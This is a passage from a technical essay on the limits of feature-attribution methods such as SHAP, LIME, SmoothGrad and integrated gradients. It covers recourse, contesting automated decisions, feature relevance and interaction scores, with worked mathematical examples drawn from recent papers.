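The function x² shows why. Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1/2 and can move by at most 1. Someone at x = 2 has to move right, and someone at x = −2 has to move left. Between −1/4 and 1/4, both directions work. If the attribution's sign is to give each person a direction that works, it has to change from negative to positive somewhere in that interval. If the attribution is continuous, it passes through zero there, and at that point it gives no direction even though either would work.

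SmoothGrad has this problem. Its attribution for x² is 2x, which is 0 at x = 0. This affects only a single point, but in an example from Fokkema and colleagues, a whole group of people gets no usable direction. A program accepts a portrait if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected portrait, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all gave zero for every pixel, and neither LIME nor SHAP indicated a change that would help. A squared difference has a slope of zero where the difference is zero, so the portraits with the least contrast get the least guidance, although darkening the background would fix them.

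The counterexample for integrated gradients is less convincing. The model is e^(−x²), which peaks at 0, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to lower the output. The attribution is e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative on both sides of the peak, so a user who follows its sign always moves left. If they start more than δ to the right of the peak, moving left raises the output. But dividing the attribution by the signed distance from the baseline gives the right direction here. The same correction does nothing for 3t − 2t².

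The conflict between recourse and stability need not harm applicants, since two nearly identical applicants can get opposite advice and neither is worse off if both pieces of advice work. Fokkema and colleagues put recourse first. The theorem is a stronger objection to judging attribution methods by their stability, because a method that is continuous for every model, such as SmoothGrad, must fail to provide recourse for some models.

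A direction can have both properties if the set of acceptable inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The nearest acceptable input is then unique and shifts smoothly as x moves, so the direction towards it has both properties. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding a single squared feature can break it. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of directions. In the example of x², a person near 0 would then learn that they can move either way, which is more useful than being told only one.

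### Contesting a decision

A person seeking recourse takes the decision as given and looks for a way to get a better one next time. A rejected applicant may instead believe the decision was wrong and want to contest it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes contesting as backward-looking because its aim is to change a decision already made. Many legal scholars and computer scientists have hoped that explanations would help people contest decisions.

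Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's predicted chance of repayment. The applicant finds this absurd and concludes that the model is faulty. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that if the applicant's intuition is correct and LIME's linear fit is good enough, at least one of the model's probabilities near the applicant must be wrong. But it may be the probability for somebody who asked for a slightly larger loan. The applicant's own probability can still be right, and even if it is wrong, it may lie on the correct side of the threshold for approval.

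They reach similar conclusions about counterfactual explanations and about anchors, which are rules that keep the model's decision the same for most nearby inputs. Both methods can reveal that the model makes a wrong decision on some nearby input, but not that the decision about a particular applicant was wrong. Since most models make some errors, a lender has little reason to reverse a decision because of a nearby one. A nearby error may still be a good reason to ask a person to review the case.

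Shapley values provide even less. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a variant that uses counterfactual inputs as its baseline, and argue that it relies too heavily on predictions far from the applicant to reliably detect even an error nearby. The curves from the start of this section show the problem. Suppose more savings should never lower a score. Then 3t − 2t² is wrong at t = 1, because it is falling there, but its attribution of 1 looks reasonable. An attribution of −5 suggests a serious error in t + 8 × max(0, 3/4 − t), even though that function is rising at t = 1, as it should be.

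Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would justify, by the lender's own standards, reversing a decision. One is disagreement among equally good models. If 30 of 100 models from the same training process would approve the applicant and 70 would not, then at least 30 of them are wrong about this person, whatever the right decision is. A model drawn at random from that process therefore has at least about a 30% chance of being wrong about the applicant. This is a stronger objection than an odd-looking attribution, but it applies to the training process, and the lender's rejection may still be correct.

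A person can also contest a decision by showing that the data was wrong. If the lender recorded the wrong income, and the model approves the application once the income is corrected, the lender can hardly defend the rejection without going against its own model. Showing this requires the model's output for the corrected input, which attributions for the original input don't provide. Finally, a person can offer evidence that the features don't include. A student whom a program accuses of cheating might produce dated drafts of the essay, and these can overturn the accusation even if it was the best conclusion possible from the program's data.

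## Concluding that a feature does not matter

People also use attributions to decide what they can leave out. Drug trials admit only patients who meet a list of medical criteria, and strict criteria make it hard to enrol enough patients. Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, looked for criteria that lung-cancer trials could relax. Their program, Trial Pathfinder, used the health records of 61,094 patients, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021). It imitated completed trials under different combinations of criteria and calculated each combination's hazard ratio, which is roughly the death rate with the new treatment divided by the death rate without it.

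Each criterion is a player in this game, and its Shapley value is its average effect on the hazard ratio over all combinations of the other criteria (Ismail, Al-Zoubi and colleagues, 2023, *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*). The Trial Pathfinder team concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival", in a passage that Bilodeau and colleagues quote.

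A feature can matter even if its Shapley value is 0. Suppose a trial has two possible criteria, A and B, and the hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither, 0.70 with either one alone and 0.80 with both. Adding A first lowers the ratio by 0.10, and adding it after B raises the ratio by 0.10, so A's Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. But a trial that uses both criteria could lower its hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.70 by dropping A.

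The team's practical advice may still be right, because more direct evidence supports it. The Stanford Daily's *New AI model could make clinical trials more inclusive* reports that relaxing the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients on average and also lowered the hazard ratio. This result comes from comparing two imitated trials and doesn't require Shapley values. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* (2025) cites a simulation of many combinations of criteria for the same cancer, in which the hazard ratio varied little. If no combination changes the ratio much, no criterion can have a large effect. A near-zero average can't establish this, because large effects that cancel out would also produce one.

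With a machine-learning model, the claim that a feature doesn't matter can be about one prediction or about the whole model.

### What is enough for one prediction

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Without the minimality requirement, every feature would be relevant, because the set of all features is always sufficient.

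One of their examples is a model with three features that are each 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the model returns x₂, and if x₁ = 0, it returns x₃. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and there are two minimal sufficient sets. Fixing features 1 and 2 is enough because the output is then x₂, which is 1. Fixing features 2 and 3 is also enough because x₂ and x₃ are both 1, so the output is 1 whatever x₁ is. Each feature is in at least one of these sets, so all three are relevant. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient set is {1, 2}, so feature 3 is irrelevant there.

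Irrelevant features are also never needed to change a prediction. If someone gets a different output by changing a set of features that includes an irrelevant one, they could have done so by changing only some of the others. So changing an irrelevant feature alone never changes the output. The model may still use that feature for other inputs, as this model uses x₃ whenever x₁ = 0.

SHAP values don't reflect this distinction. With all eight inputs equally likely as the baseline, the values for x₁, x₂ and x₃ at (1, 1, 1) are 0, 3/8 and 1/8. x₁ gets zero even though it determines which of the other two features the model uses. If only x₂ is known, learning that x₁ = 1 raises the average output from 3/4 to 1. If only x₃ is known, it lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2. These two effects have equal weight and cancel. If neither or both of the other features are known, learning x₁ doesn't change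 the average.

The features here are independent, as they are in all of these authors' examples below, so interventional and conditional values are the same.

### An irrelevant feature in first place

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) work through a decision tree where the mismatch is worse. The tree has four binary features and returns 1 only if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. They explain its output at (0, 0, 0, 0), which is 0.

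The only minimal sufficient set is {2, 3, 4}. If those three features are 0, the output is 0 whatever x₁ is. If any one of them is free to vary, changing it to 1 changes the output when x₁ is 0. So feature 1 is irrelevant and the others are relevant.

To get the SHAP value of feature 1, one compares the average output with and without the knowledge that x₁ = 0:

| Other features known to be 0 | Average output, x₁ unknown | Average output, x₁ = 0 | Change | Total weight |
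| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| Any one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Any two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted sum is 11/64, or about 0.172. Features 2, 3 and 4 get −23/192 each, or about −0.120. The four values add up to −3/16, the output minus the average output, as completeness requires. But ranking the features by the size of their values puts feature 1, the irrelevant one, first.

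Only the last row describes the input the user asked about. The other three features are 0 in that input, so x₁ has no effect on the output. The other rows describe the average effect of x₁ = 0 when some of the other features could still be 1. Setting x₁ to 0 makes an output of 1 possible, which raises the average.

Marques-Silva and Huang don't accept the defence that feature 1 has a positive value and so can't be a reason for an output of 0, because feature 1 plays no part in changing the output to 1 either. They also found functions where an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

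### How common this is

They found these by checking all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables on each of the 16 possible inputs, a total of 1,048,544 cases.

| What goes wrong | Functions where it happens for at least one input | Occurrences per 100 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value | 99.67% | 74.6 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0 |
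| The same, and both values have the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1 |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16 |

The percentages of functions are higher than the rates per case because a function counts even if the problem occurs for only one of its 16 inputs.

The first row is also less serious than it looks. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with two qualifications, and an applicant has only the second. Lacking the first is enough for rejection, so the second is irrelevant. The SHAP values are −3/8 for the first qualification and 1/8 for the second. The 1/8 reflects that having the second qualification does improve an applicant's chances on average, and few people would find the explanation misleading. The second row is a bigger problem because many people use attributions mainly to rank features.

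Neither column is an estimate for trained models, because most truth tables with four variables are irregular in a way that a lender's model probably isn't. The revised version in *Communications of the ACM*, *Explainability is Not a Game*, refers to later work that found some of the same problems in practical decision trees and decision graphs.

Huang and Marques-Silva proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that these problems occur for any number of features above two or three. One construction adds a feature that switches between two functions. At the given input, both functions return the same output and have the same minimal sufficient sets, but their average outputs differ. The switch is irrelevant to the prediction, yet knowing its position changes the average output, so it gets a non-zero Shapley value.

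### Outputs other than yes and no

*Explainability is Not a Game* gives an example with more than two possible outputs. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up, based on whether they are an honours student, whether they come from an urban household, and whether they study humanities, arts or sciences. The example compares two models, which both predict 1 for every honours student and 0 for most others. They differ only in their predictions for arts students who are not honours students.

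The student in question is an honours student from an urban household who studies sciences. Honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, so it is the only relevant feature. With all twelve possible inputs equally likely, the SHAP values are:

| | Prediction for non-honours arts students | Honours | Household | Field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 4 if non-urban, 7 if urban | 0 | 0.08 | −0.50 |
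| Second model | 2 if non-urban, 3 if urban | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.22 |

In the first model, the only feature that matters gets an attribution of zero, while both of the others get nonzero attributions. The attributions are never this completely wrong for a Boolean function of four variables. The zero again results from effects that cancel. Being an honours student raises the prediction from 0 to 1 among science students, but lowers the average from 11/6 to 1 among all students. The explanation for a science student thus depends on what the model predicts for arts students, much as outputs for distant inputs determine the attribution in the proof of the impossibility theorem.

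One could still suspect that the trouble comes from outputs that jump between a few values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, therefore turned to regression models. They count an output as unchanged if it stays within a chosen tolerance, and otherwise define relevance as before. Their simplest model has two features and a parameter α, which can be any number except zero:

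| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), x₁ = 1 alone guarantees an output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 1 − α when nothing is known, 1 when x₁ is known and 1 + α when x₂ is known. The SHAP value of feature 1 is therefore ½ × α + ½ × (−α) = 0. The value of feature 2 is ½ × 2α + ½ × 0 = α, which can be arbitrarily large.

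Létoffé and colleagues then built a continuous function of two numbers between 0 and 2 that has the same four averages. At (1, 1), its output rises with x₁ at a rate of at least 1 and doesn't change with x₂. The SHAP values are still 0 for x₁ and α for x₂, so they are wrong even about small changes. This happens even though the function has a limit on how fast its output can change, a property that researchers value because it protects models against small malicious changes to the input. The function does have to get steeper as α grows. Létoffé and colleagues also describe how to smooth the creases without changing the SHAP values.

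### Average effect and logical relevance

The tree is consistent with Shapley's null-player condition, because x₁ changes v. Marques-Silva and Huang quote Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko's 2010 claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a value of zero. The claim is true for independent features if "no influence" means that the model ignores the feature on every input, but the tree shows that it is false if the phrase refers to a single prediction.

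A defender of SHAP can therefore reply, as with recourse, that the values measure something else. In the tree, they correctly reflect that x₁ = 0 makes an output of 1 more likely on average. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that some explanation methods aim to rank features, not to find sufficient sets, but they think a ranking shouldn't put a feature that plays no part in a prediction above one that does.

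Logical relevance also has weaknesses as a standard. It is all or nothing, so a set of features that fixes the output in 999 of 1,000 combinations of the others is not sufficient. It also counts combinations that never occur. Suppose a model returns the product of two features that are always equal in real data. Either feature determines the output on that data, but neither is sufficient at (1, 1) by the logical definition, because the model would return 0 at (0, 1) and (1, 0).

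The defence works for someone who wants to know about average effects. It doesn't help a rejected applicant who concludes from a value of zero that the feature played no part, or a doctor who concludes from a large value that the diagnosis depended on that feature. Both conclusions are about one prediction, and the examples show that both can be false.

Another response is to change the score. Huang and Marques-Silva proposed calculating it from the list of all minimal sufficient sets, so that irrelevant features get zero and relevant ones get a non-zero score. Létoffé and colleagues also refer to corrected SHAP scores from their other papers.

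Shapley's formula can achieve the same with a different value function. Let v(S) be 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes an insufficient set sufficient, so irrelevant features are null players and get zero. In the tree, feature 1 then gets 0 and the others get 1/3 each. For the model that reads either x₂ or x₃, the game at (1, 1, 1) is the same as Shapley's glove market. A sufficient set must contain feature 2 and at least one of features 1 and 3, just as a pair of gloves requires the right glove and one of two left gloves. Feature 2 gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each.

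Such scores are hard to compute. To show that a set of features is sufficient, one must check that no combination of values for the other features would change the output, and a complex model has far too many combinations to try one by one. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that the computation is hard even for some simple models whose ordinary SHAP values are quick to compute. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is likely to produce scores that respect relevance for those models.

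### Zero at every data point

Researchers often judge whether a feature matters to the whole model by averaging its absolute SHAP values over many data points. They then rank the features by these averages and may discard the lowest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues collected examples from science, including studies of safe drinking water and invasive trees. In most of these examples, the researchers concentrated on the top features and were cautious about discarding the rest.

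Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative values from cancelling between data points. An average of exactly zero therefore means that the feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point, but the model can still use the feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a model on data that form a ring, where the output clearly depends on both features but feature 1 has an interventional SHAP value of zero everywhere on the ring.

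A ring with only four points is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the data consist of (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1), all equally common, and the model is

f = x₁ × (1 − 4x₂²)

The output equals x₁ at every data point. The first two points have x₂ = 0, so the bracket is 1 and the output is x₁. The other two have x₁ = 0, so the output is also 0.

To explain the output of 1 at (1, 0), one needs four averages. The average output over the data is 0. If x₁ = 1 is known, x₂ is 0 half the time, which gives an output of 1, and −1 or 1 the other half, which gives −3, so the average is −1. If x₂ = 0 is known, the output is x₁, which averages 0. With both known, the output is 1. The SHAP values are

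φ₁ = ½ × (−1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0 and φ₂ = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − (−1)) = 1

At (−1, 0), the attributions to features 1 and 2 are 0 and −1, and at the other two points both are 0. So feature 1's average attribution is zero, although the output equals x₁ on all the data. Feature 2 receives all the attribution, even though it has the same value at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the outputs are 1 and −1. A developer who discarded feature 1 could not tell those two points apart.

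The misleading contribution comes from the model's output of −3 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), two inputs that do not occur in the data. I chose those outputs to make the effects cancel exactly, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a contribution of exactly zero at every data point. But someone who wants to hide which features a model uses can also choose its outputs on inputs outside the data.

### Why the extended support is enough

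Checking the SHAP values for inputs like (1, 1) as well avoids this mistake. The data support is the set of inputs that can occur, which here has four points. The extended support also includes every other combination of the feature values found in those inputs. Since x₁ and x₂ can each be −1, 0 or 1, it has nine points. At (1, 1), the SHAP value of feature 1 is ½ × (−1) + ½ × (−3) = −2, which shows that the model uses the feature.

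Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that this always works. A feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on that feature anywhere on the extended support. The harder half of the proof starts from SHAP values of zero and goes as follows:

1. Split the Shapley formula into two weighted sums. A collects the terms v(S) for sets that include feature i, and B collects the terms for sets that don't. The SHAP value is A − B.
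2. B doesn't depend on xᵢ, because every term in it fills in feature i from the data.
3. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support, A equals B, so A doesn't depend on xᵢ either.
4. Different models always give different A's, and every A that doesn't depend on xᵢ comes from a model that doesn't depend on xᵢ. The model itself therefore ignores feature i.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the theory of Lie algebras to show that different models give different A's, which is most of the argument. The argument fails if the SHAP values are zero only on the data, because A then equals B at too few points. In the small ring, that gives four equations for nine unknown outputs, so a model that uses feature 1 can still satisfy them.

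The result makes it safe to discard a feature, because a model that ignores the feature on the extended support also ignores it on the data. But the test can also lead us to keep unnecessary features. In the earlier example, where f = x₁ and the two features are always equal, we would keep x₁ even though the other feature always has the same value.

### Small averages and shuffled columns

In practice, averages are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved a second theorem for small ones. It uses the extended distribution, in which each feature takes its usual values with their usual frequencies but independently of the others. Suppose a model f has n features and outputs between 0 and 1, and that both the inputs to explain and the values for missing features are drawn from the extended distribution. If the average absolute SHAP value of feature i is at most ε, then some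 function g that doesn't use feature i has a mean squared difference from f of less than n²ε.

Small SHAP values can show that a feature matters little if the features are independent. Any function of independent features is a sum of uncorrelated parts, one for each set of features. A feature's SHAP value includes all of the part that depends on it alone, half of each part it shares with one other feature, a third of each part it shares with two, and so on. These parts may cancel at particular inputs, but they can't cancel at every input because they are uncorrelated. So if a feature's SHAP values are small in magnitude on average, every part that involves it must be small too.

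In the small ring, the part that belongs to feature 1 alone is −x₁, and its half of the shared part is x₁(1 − 2x₂²). At (1, 0) these are −1 and 1, which cancel. At (1, 1) both are −1, which gives the −2 found above. All the data points happen to lie where the two terms cancel.

The factor n² appears because a part shared by all n features adds only 1/n of itself to each SHAP value. It also makes the guarantee weak. For outputs between 0 and 1, a suitable constant has a mean squared error of at most 1/4. With 20 features, n² is 400, so the theorem guarantees a lower error than that only if ε is below 1/1,600. The theorem therefore guarantees little about a feature with an average SHAP value of 0.01.

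The error in the theorem is also an average over recombined inputs, and real inputs may be rare among them. If ten yes-or-no features are always equal and each is "yes" half the time, only 2 of the 1,024 equally likely recombinations can occur in reality. Even if g were off by 1 on both, the mean squared error would rise by only about 0.002. The theorem for exact zeros doesn't have this problem, because it covers every point.

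A user can apply the second theorem by shuffling each column of the data table separately. If the rows are patients and the columns are measurements, each column keeps the same values, but each row now mixes values from different patients. The shuffled rows behave much like a sample from the extended distribution. For a large table built from the four-point ring, about a quarter of the shuffled rows would be corners such as (1, 1), which the original table never contains. The user then runs KernelSHAP with the shuffled rows as both the background and the inputs to explain, and averages the absolute SHAP values. This requires no change to the SHAP software.

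A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, whether or not its results are close to the exact SHAP values. KernelSHAP's regression also produces a weighted sum of the values v(S). The proof requires that no set that includes feature i has a negative weight and that the full set has a weight of 1/n. Both conditions hold in the limit that KernelSHAP approaches with more data. The guarantee includes an extra term for the distance between the computed average and that limit, so the results can still be misleading if KernelSHAP uses too little data.

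Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer their procedure to people who already use average SHAP values to select features. They don't recommend it as a first choice, since better methods exist. A developer who wants to drop a feature can also retrain the model without it and compare the accuracy. That shows whether a new model can be as accurate without the feature, but not whether the old model used it.

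## What must be known about the model before an attribution is informative

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem assumes a rich class of possible models, so attributions may support firmer conclusions if the user knows more about the model in advance. Günther and colleagues worked out how much a user has to know for several kinds of explanation and model.

### What an explanation rules out

Suppose a user knows the model class, such as linear functions or decision trees, and sees the model's output at x. The model could then be any function in the class with that output at x. An explanation narrows the possibilities to the functions that would have received the same explanation.

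Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the short list of functions limits what the model could predict on other inputs. More precisely, for some number of inputs drawn at random from the data distribution, there must be a positive chance that a function on the long list makes predictions that no function on the short list can match.

Removing a few functions from the list isn't enough to make an attribution informative. The gradient of a decision tree is zero wherever it exists, so a gradient of zero at x excludes trees that jump exactly at x. But shifting such a jump very slightly gives a tree that stays on the list and makes the same predictions on the sample.

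The result also depends on what the user already knows. The output and gradient at one point fully determine a linear function. But if the user already knows that every slope is 1, the gradient adds no information.

(An earlier version of the paper used a stricter definition, based on how well the functions on each list can fit random labels. Under the revised definition more explanations count as informative, which makes the negative results stronger.)

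### Shapley values of trees and grids

The SHAP results are for interventional values. In every row of this table except the last, the features are continuous and can occur in any combination, so two random inputs almost never have the same value for any feature.

| Model class | Are SHAP values informative? |
| --- | --- |
| Decision trees of any depth | No |
| Sums of one-feature trees of any depth | No |
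| Decision trees up to a known depth | Yes |
| Functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid | Yes |
| The same, with a known average of zero and all data on the diagonal of a square | No |

The proof for deep trees starts from the fact that the SHAP values at x depend only on the average output and the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x. Randomly drawn inputs share no values with x, so the attributions are linked to the predictions on those inputs only through the average. The user can calculate this average by completeness, but it puts no firm limit on finitely many predictions.

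For example, suppose the average is 0.5 and we want the tree to return particular probabilities for 1,000 other applicants. We can give each of them a leaf so narrow that a random applicant has a one-in-a-million chance of falling into it. Together the leaves cover a thousandth of the population, so they move the average by at most 0.001, and a small correction elsewhere restores it. If we leave the tree unchanged wherever an input shares a value with x, all the SHAP values stay the same. (When outputs have to lie between 0 and 1, the exception is an average of exactly 0 or 1, which determines every prediction.)

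The second row is more surprising, because a sum of one-feature trees has no interactions and SHAP handles such models correctly. The same construction still works within a single term. We leave the other terms unchanged, give feature 1 a narrow interval around each of the 1,000 applicants' values, and choose the term's value on each interval so that the whole sum gives the total we want. A SHAP value correctly describes one point on the term's curve relative to the curve's average, but the rest of the curve can take almost any shape. Knowing that a model has no interactions is therefore not enough to predict its outputs elsewhere.

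Limiting the depth of the tree changes this, because a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves. If matching the sample takes all of them, none are left to adjust the average output. For example, a tree might have a single split and one feature that is evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the output at x = 0.5 is 0 and the attribution is −0.2, the average output is 0.2. The attribution then rules out an output of 1 at 0.6, which the output at 0.5 alone does not. To return 1 at 0.6, the tree would have to split between 0.5 and 0.6, so between 40% and 50% of inputs would get an output of 1, and the average would be at least 0.4.

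This positive result weakens quickly as trees get deeper. The proof uses a sample with an input in every leaf, which takes at least about a thousand inputs at depth 10 and a million at depth 20. The theorem also covers a boosted model with 500 trees of depth 6, because it is equivalent to one tree of depth at most 3,000. But the proof could then require 2³⁰⁰⁰ inputs, which is more than anyone could collect. Smaller samples may be enough, but the proof doesn't establish that.

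The grid results are similar. If data can fall in every cell, a sample with one input per cell determines the function and its average, and some sets of predictions will contradict the average implied by the attributions. If all the data lie on the diagonal of a square, the SHAP values at x depend on the cells in the same row and column as x. Only the cell containing x has data, so changing the outputs of the others can produce any attributions the class allows without changing any prediction on the data. The ring-shaped data in the previous section allowed the same kind of manipulation. Conditional values don't help on the diagonal, because two features that are always equal get equal credit whatever the model does.

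### How fast the slope can change

Günther and colleagues proved that knowing a limit on the model's steepness is not enough to make its gradients informative. Adding sin(k(t − 1))/k to a function changes its output by at most 1/k but raises its slope at t = 1 by 1, and their proof confines a ripple of this kind to a tiny neighbourhood of the input. Gradients are also uninformative if the model could be any polynomial, because some polynomial will always fit a given finite set of points and have a given slope at one of them.

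As with the earlier curves, the user needs to know a limit β on how much the slope can change per unit. Polynomials have such a limit if their degree and coefficients are bounded and the inputs stay within a bounded region. The output at a distance h from the input then lies within βh²/2 of the value predicted from the slope. For the curve 3t − 2t², the slope at t = 1 is −1 and β is 4, so the user can conclude that the output is between 1.08 and 1.12 at t = 0.9, between 1 and 2 at t = 0.5, and between 0 and 4 at t = 0. The gradient is therefore informative near the input but nearly useless at the baseline.

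A limit on β also makes a complete attribution more useful. For a model with one feature and a baseline one unit below the input, the attribution is the average slope over that unit. The slope at the input can differ from this average by at most β/2. An attribution of 1 therefore guarantees that the output is rising at the input if β is below 2. With β = 4, the slope there could be anything from −1 to 3, so the model could be either t or 3t − 2t².

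A developer can also supply the missing knowledge along with the explanation. Günther and colleagues consider a gradient that comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the slope changes within it. This combination is informative even if the user otherwise knows only that the slopes are continuous and bounded. Some other explanations need no such addition because they already cover a region of inputs. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest input with a different decision, every closer input must get the same decision as x. Most programs use shortcuts to search for counterfactuals, though, so they can't give that guarantee.

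### Why more explanations may not help

If one SHAP or gradient explanation is uninformative for one of these rich classes, any finite number of them is uninformative too. This includes SHAP values computed for a whole dataset, which many people use to try to understand the model as a whole. With SHAP values for 10,000 applicants, the attributions depend on the model's outputs at inputs that share a feature value with at least one of those applicants. A new applicant with continuous features almost certainly shares no feature value with any of them. For gradients, one can add a separate ripple to the model around each explained input.

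This does not contradict *InstaSHAP*, which proves that SHAP values are enough to answer any question about a model if the model class has no interactions. That theorem assumes the user has the SHAP values along whole lines through the input, and for a continuous feature there are infinitely many of them.

A finite number of explanations can be enough if a feature has only a few possible values. In the lender's term c(6 − c), where c is the number of credit cards, explanations for seven applicants, one for each number of cards from zero to six, reveal the whole term up to a constant. For continuous features, people usually plot the SHAP values against the feature and imagine a curve through the dots. This is often reasonable, but the user is assuming that the curve has no unexpected jumps or bends between the dots, which the attributions don't show.

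The definition is also demanding, because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. If the average output is 0.5, 1,000 random applicants are extremely unlikely to all score above 0.9. But because this is possible, attributions that only make it unlikely don't count as informative about it. Günther and colleagues leave an extension to conclusions that hold with high probability for future work. I therefore read their negative results as ruling out guarantees, but leaving open whether attributions can make some conclusions more or less likely.

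An informative explanation can still be useless for answering the user's question. Suppose the model could be any function of two features that are each 0 or 1, and the user sees the attributions that the "and" and "or" models share at (1, 1). The user can deduce that the output at (0, 0) is 0 and that the outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equal. This rules out many functions, so the explanation is informative. But "and" and "or" both remain possible, so the user still can't tell what happens when x₁ drops to 0.

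Günther and colleagues accept this and describe informativeness as necessary but by no means sufficient. Their definition doesn't specify which predictions an explanation rules out, how a user could identify them, or whether the explanation gives enough information to be useful.

### Linear and additive models

Attributions work most clearly for linear models. As in the earlier income example, dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the feature's weight. If the same applicant's debts are one unit below average and receive an attribution of 4, the weight of debts is −4. With all the weights and one output, the user can calculate the constant and predict any other applicant's score.

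Recovering a model's weights from its attributions also requires knowing the baseline. If an applicant's value for a feature is exactly average, the attribution is 0 whatever the weight is, but the explanation for a second applicant can provide the missing weight.

A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up a separate curve for each feature. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that each feature's interventional SHAP value in a GAM is the value of its curve minus the curve's average, even if the features are strongly dependent.

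In a test with ordinary software, a GAM was trained on a prediction task from US census data and explained with the default version of KernelSHAP. For the plotted feature, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve, which looked like a series of steps. A method that followed the local slope would have returned zero on the flat parts, so the result shows that SHAP values measure the height of a curve, not its steepness.

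### Interaction scores

Bordt and von Luxburg also showed that SHAP values lose information when a model isn't additive. The split described earlier for independent features, with one part for each set of features, works for any of the usual value functions. A single feature's part is what it adds on its own, and a pair's part is what the two features add together beyond their separate effects. A SHAP value combines a feature's own part with its shares of the parts for larger sets, so it could come from one simple effect or from many interactions.

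An obvious remedy is to report the interactions separately. For two features, the interaction is

v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The product x₁x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 have the same Shapley values at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), but the interaction between the inputs contributes 1 to the product and 0 to the average. Each input alone contributes 0 to the product and 1/2 to the average. To find the output after x₁ returns to its baseline, the user removes every contribution that involves x₁, which correctly leaves 0 for the product and 1/2 for the average.

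There are several families of interaction scores. Bordt and von Luxburg's own version is called n-Shapley values, where n is the size of the largest sets that get a score, and Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP are two others. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that all three agree if the model has no interactions among more than n features and the value function is interventional. Otherwise they have to distribute the larger interactions among the smaller sets, and they do it differently. The product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, consists of one three-way interaction of size 1. If the scores stop at pairs, the formulas in *InstaSHAP* give these results:

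| Method | Each single feature | Each pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 |
| n-Shapley and Faith-SHAP | −1/6 | 1/2 |

Both rows add up to 1, but no pair of features has any effect in this model unless the third is present too. A user who saw only the second row might also think that each feature lowers the output. So pair scores can mislead users about three-way interactions, just as SHAP values can mislead them about pairwise ones. Similarly, *InstaSHAP* proves that Faith-SHAP scores for sets of up to k features are enough to answer every question about a model class only if the class has no interactions among more than k features.

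The interaction score also depends on the value function. In the earlier example where two features are always equal and the model is f = x₁, the conditional interaction at (1, 1) is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2. The model has no interaction, so the score reflects only that the two features carry the same information. *InstaSHAP* calls this redundancy and distinguishes it from synergy, where the features have a joint effect.

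Interaction scores also can't resolve the ambiguity within a single feature. The curves t and 3t − 2t² have no interactions, and their scores are identical because the scores reflect only what happens when features are present or missing, not what the model does at values in between.

### What interaction scores cost

With 20 features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A full list of scores for sets of every size contains the same information as a list of v(S) for every set S, since adding up the scores for all the subsets of S gives v(S). A user with the full list therefore has the results of every query that the explanation was supposed to summarise.

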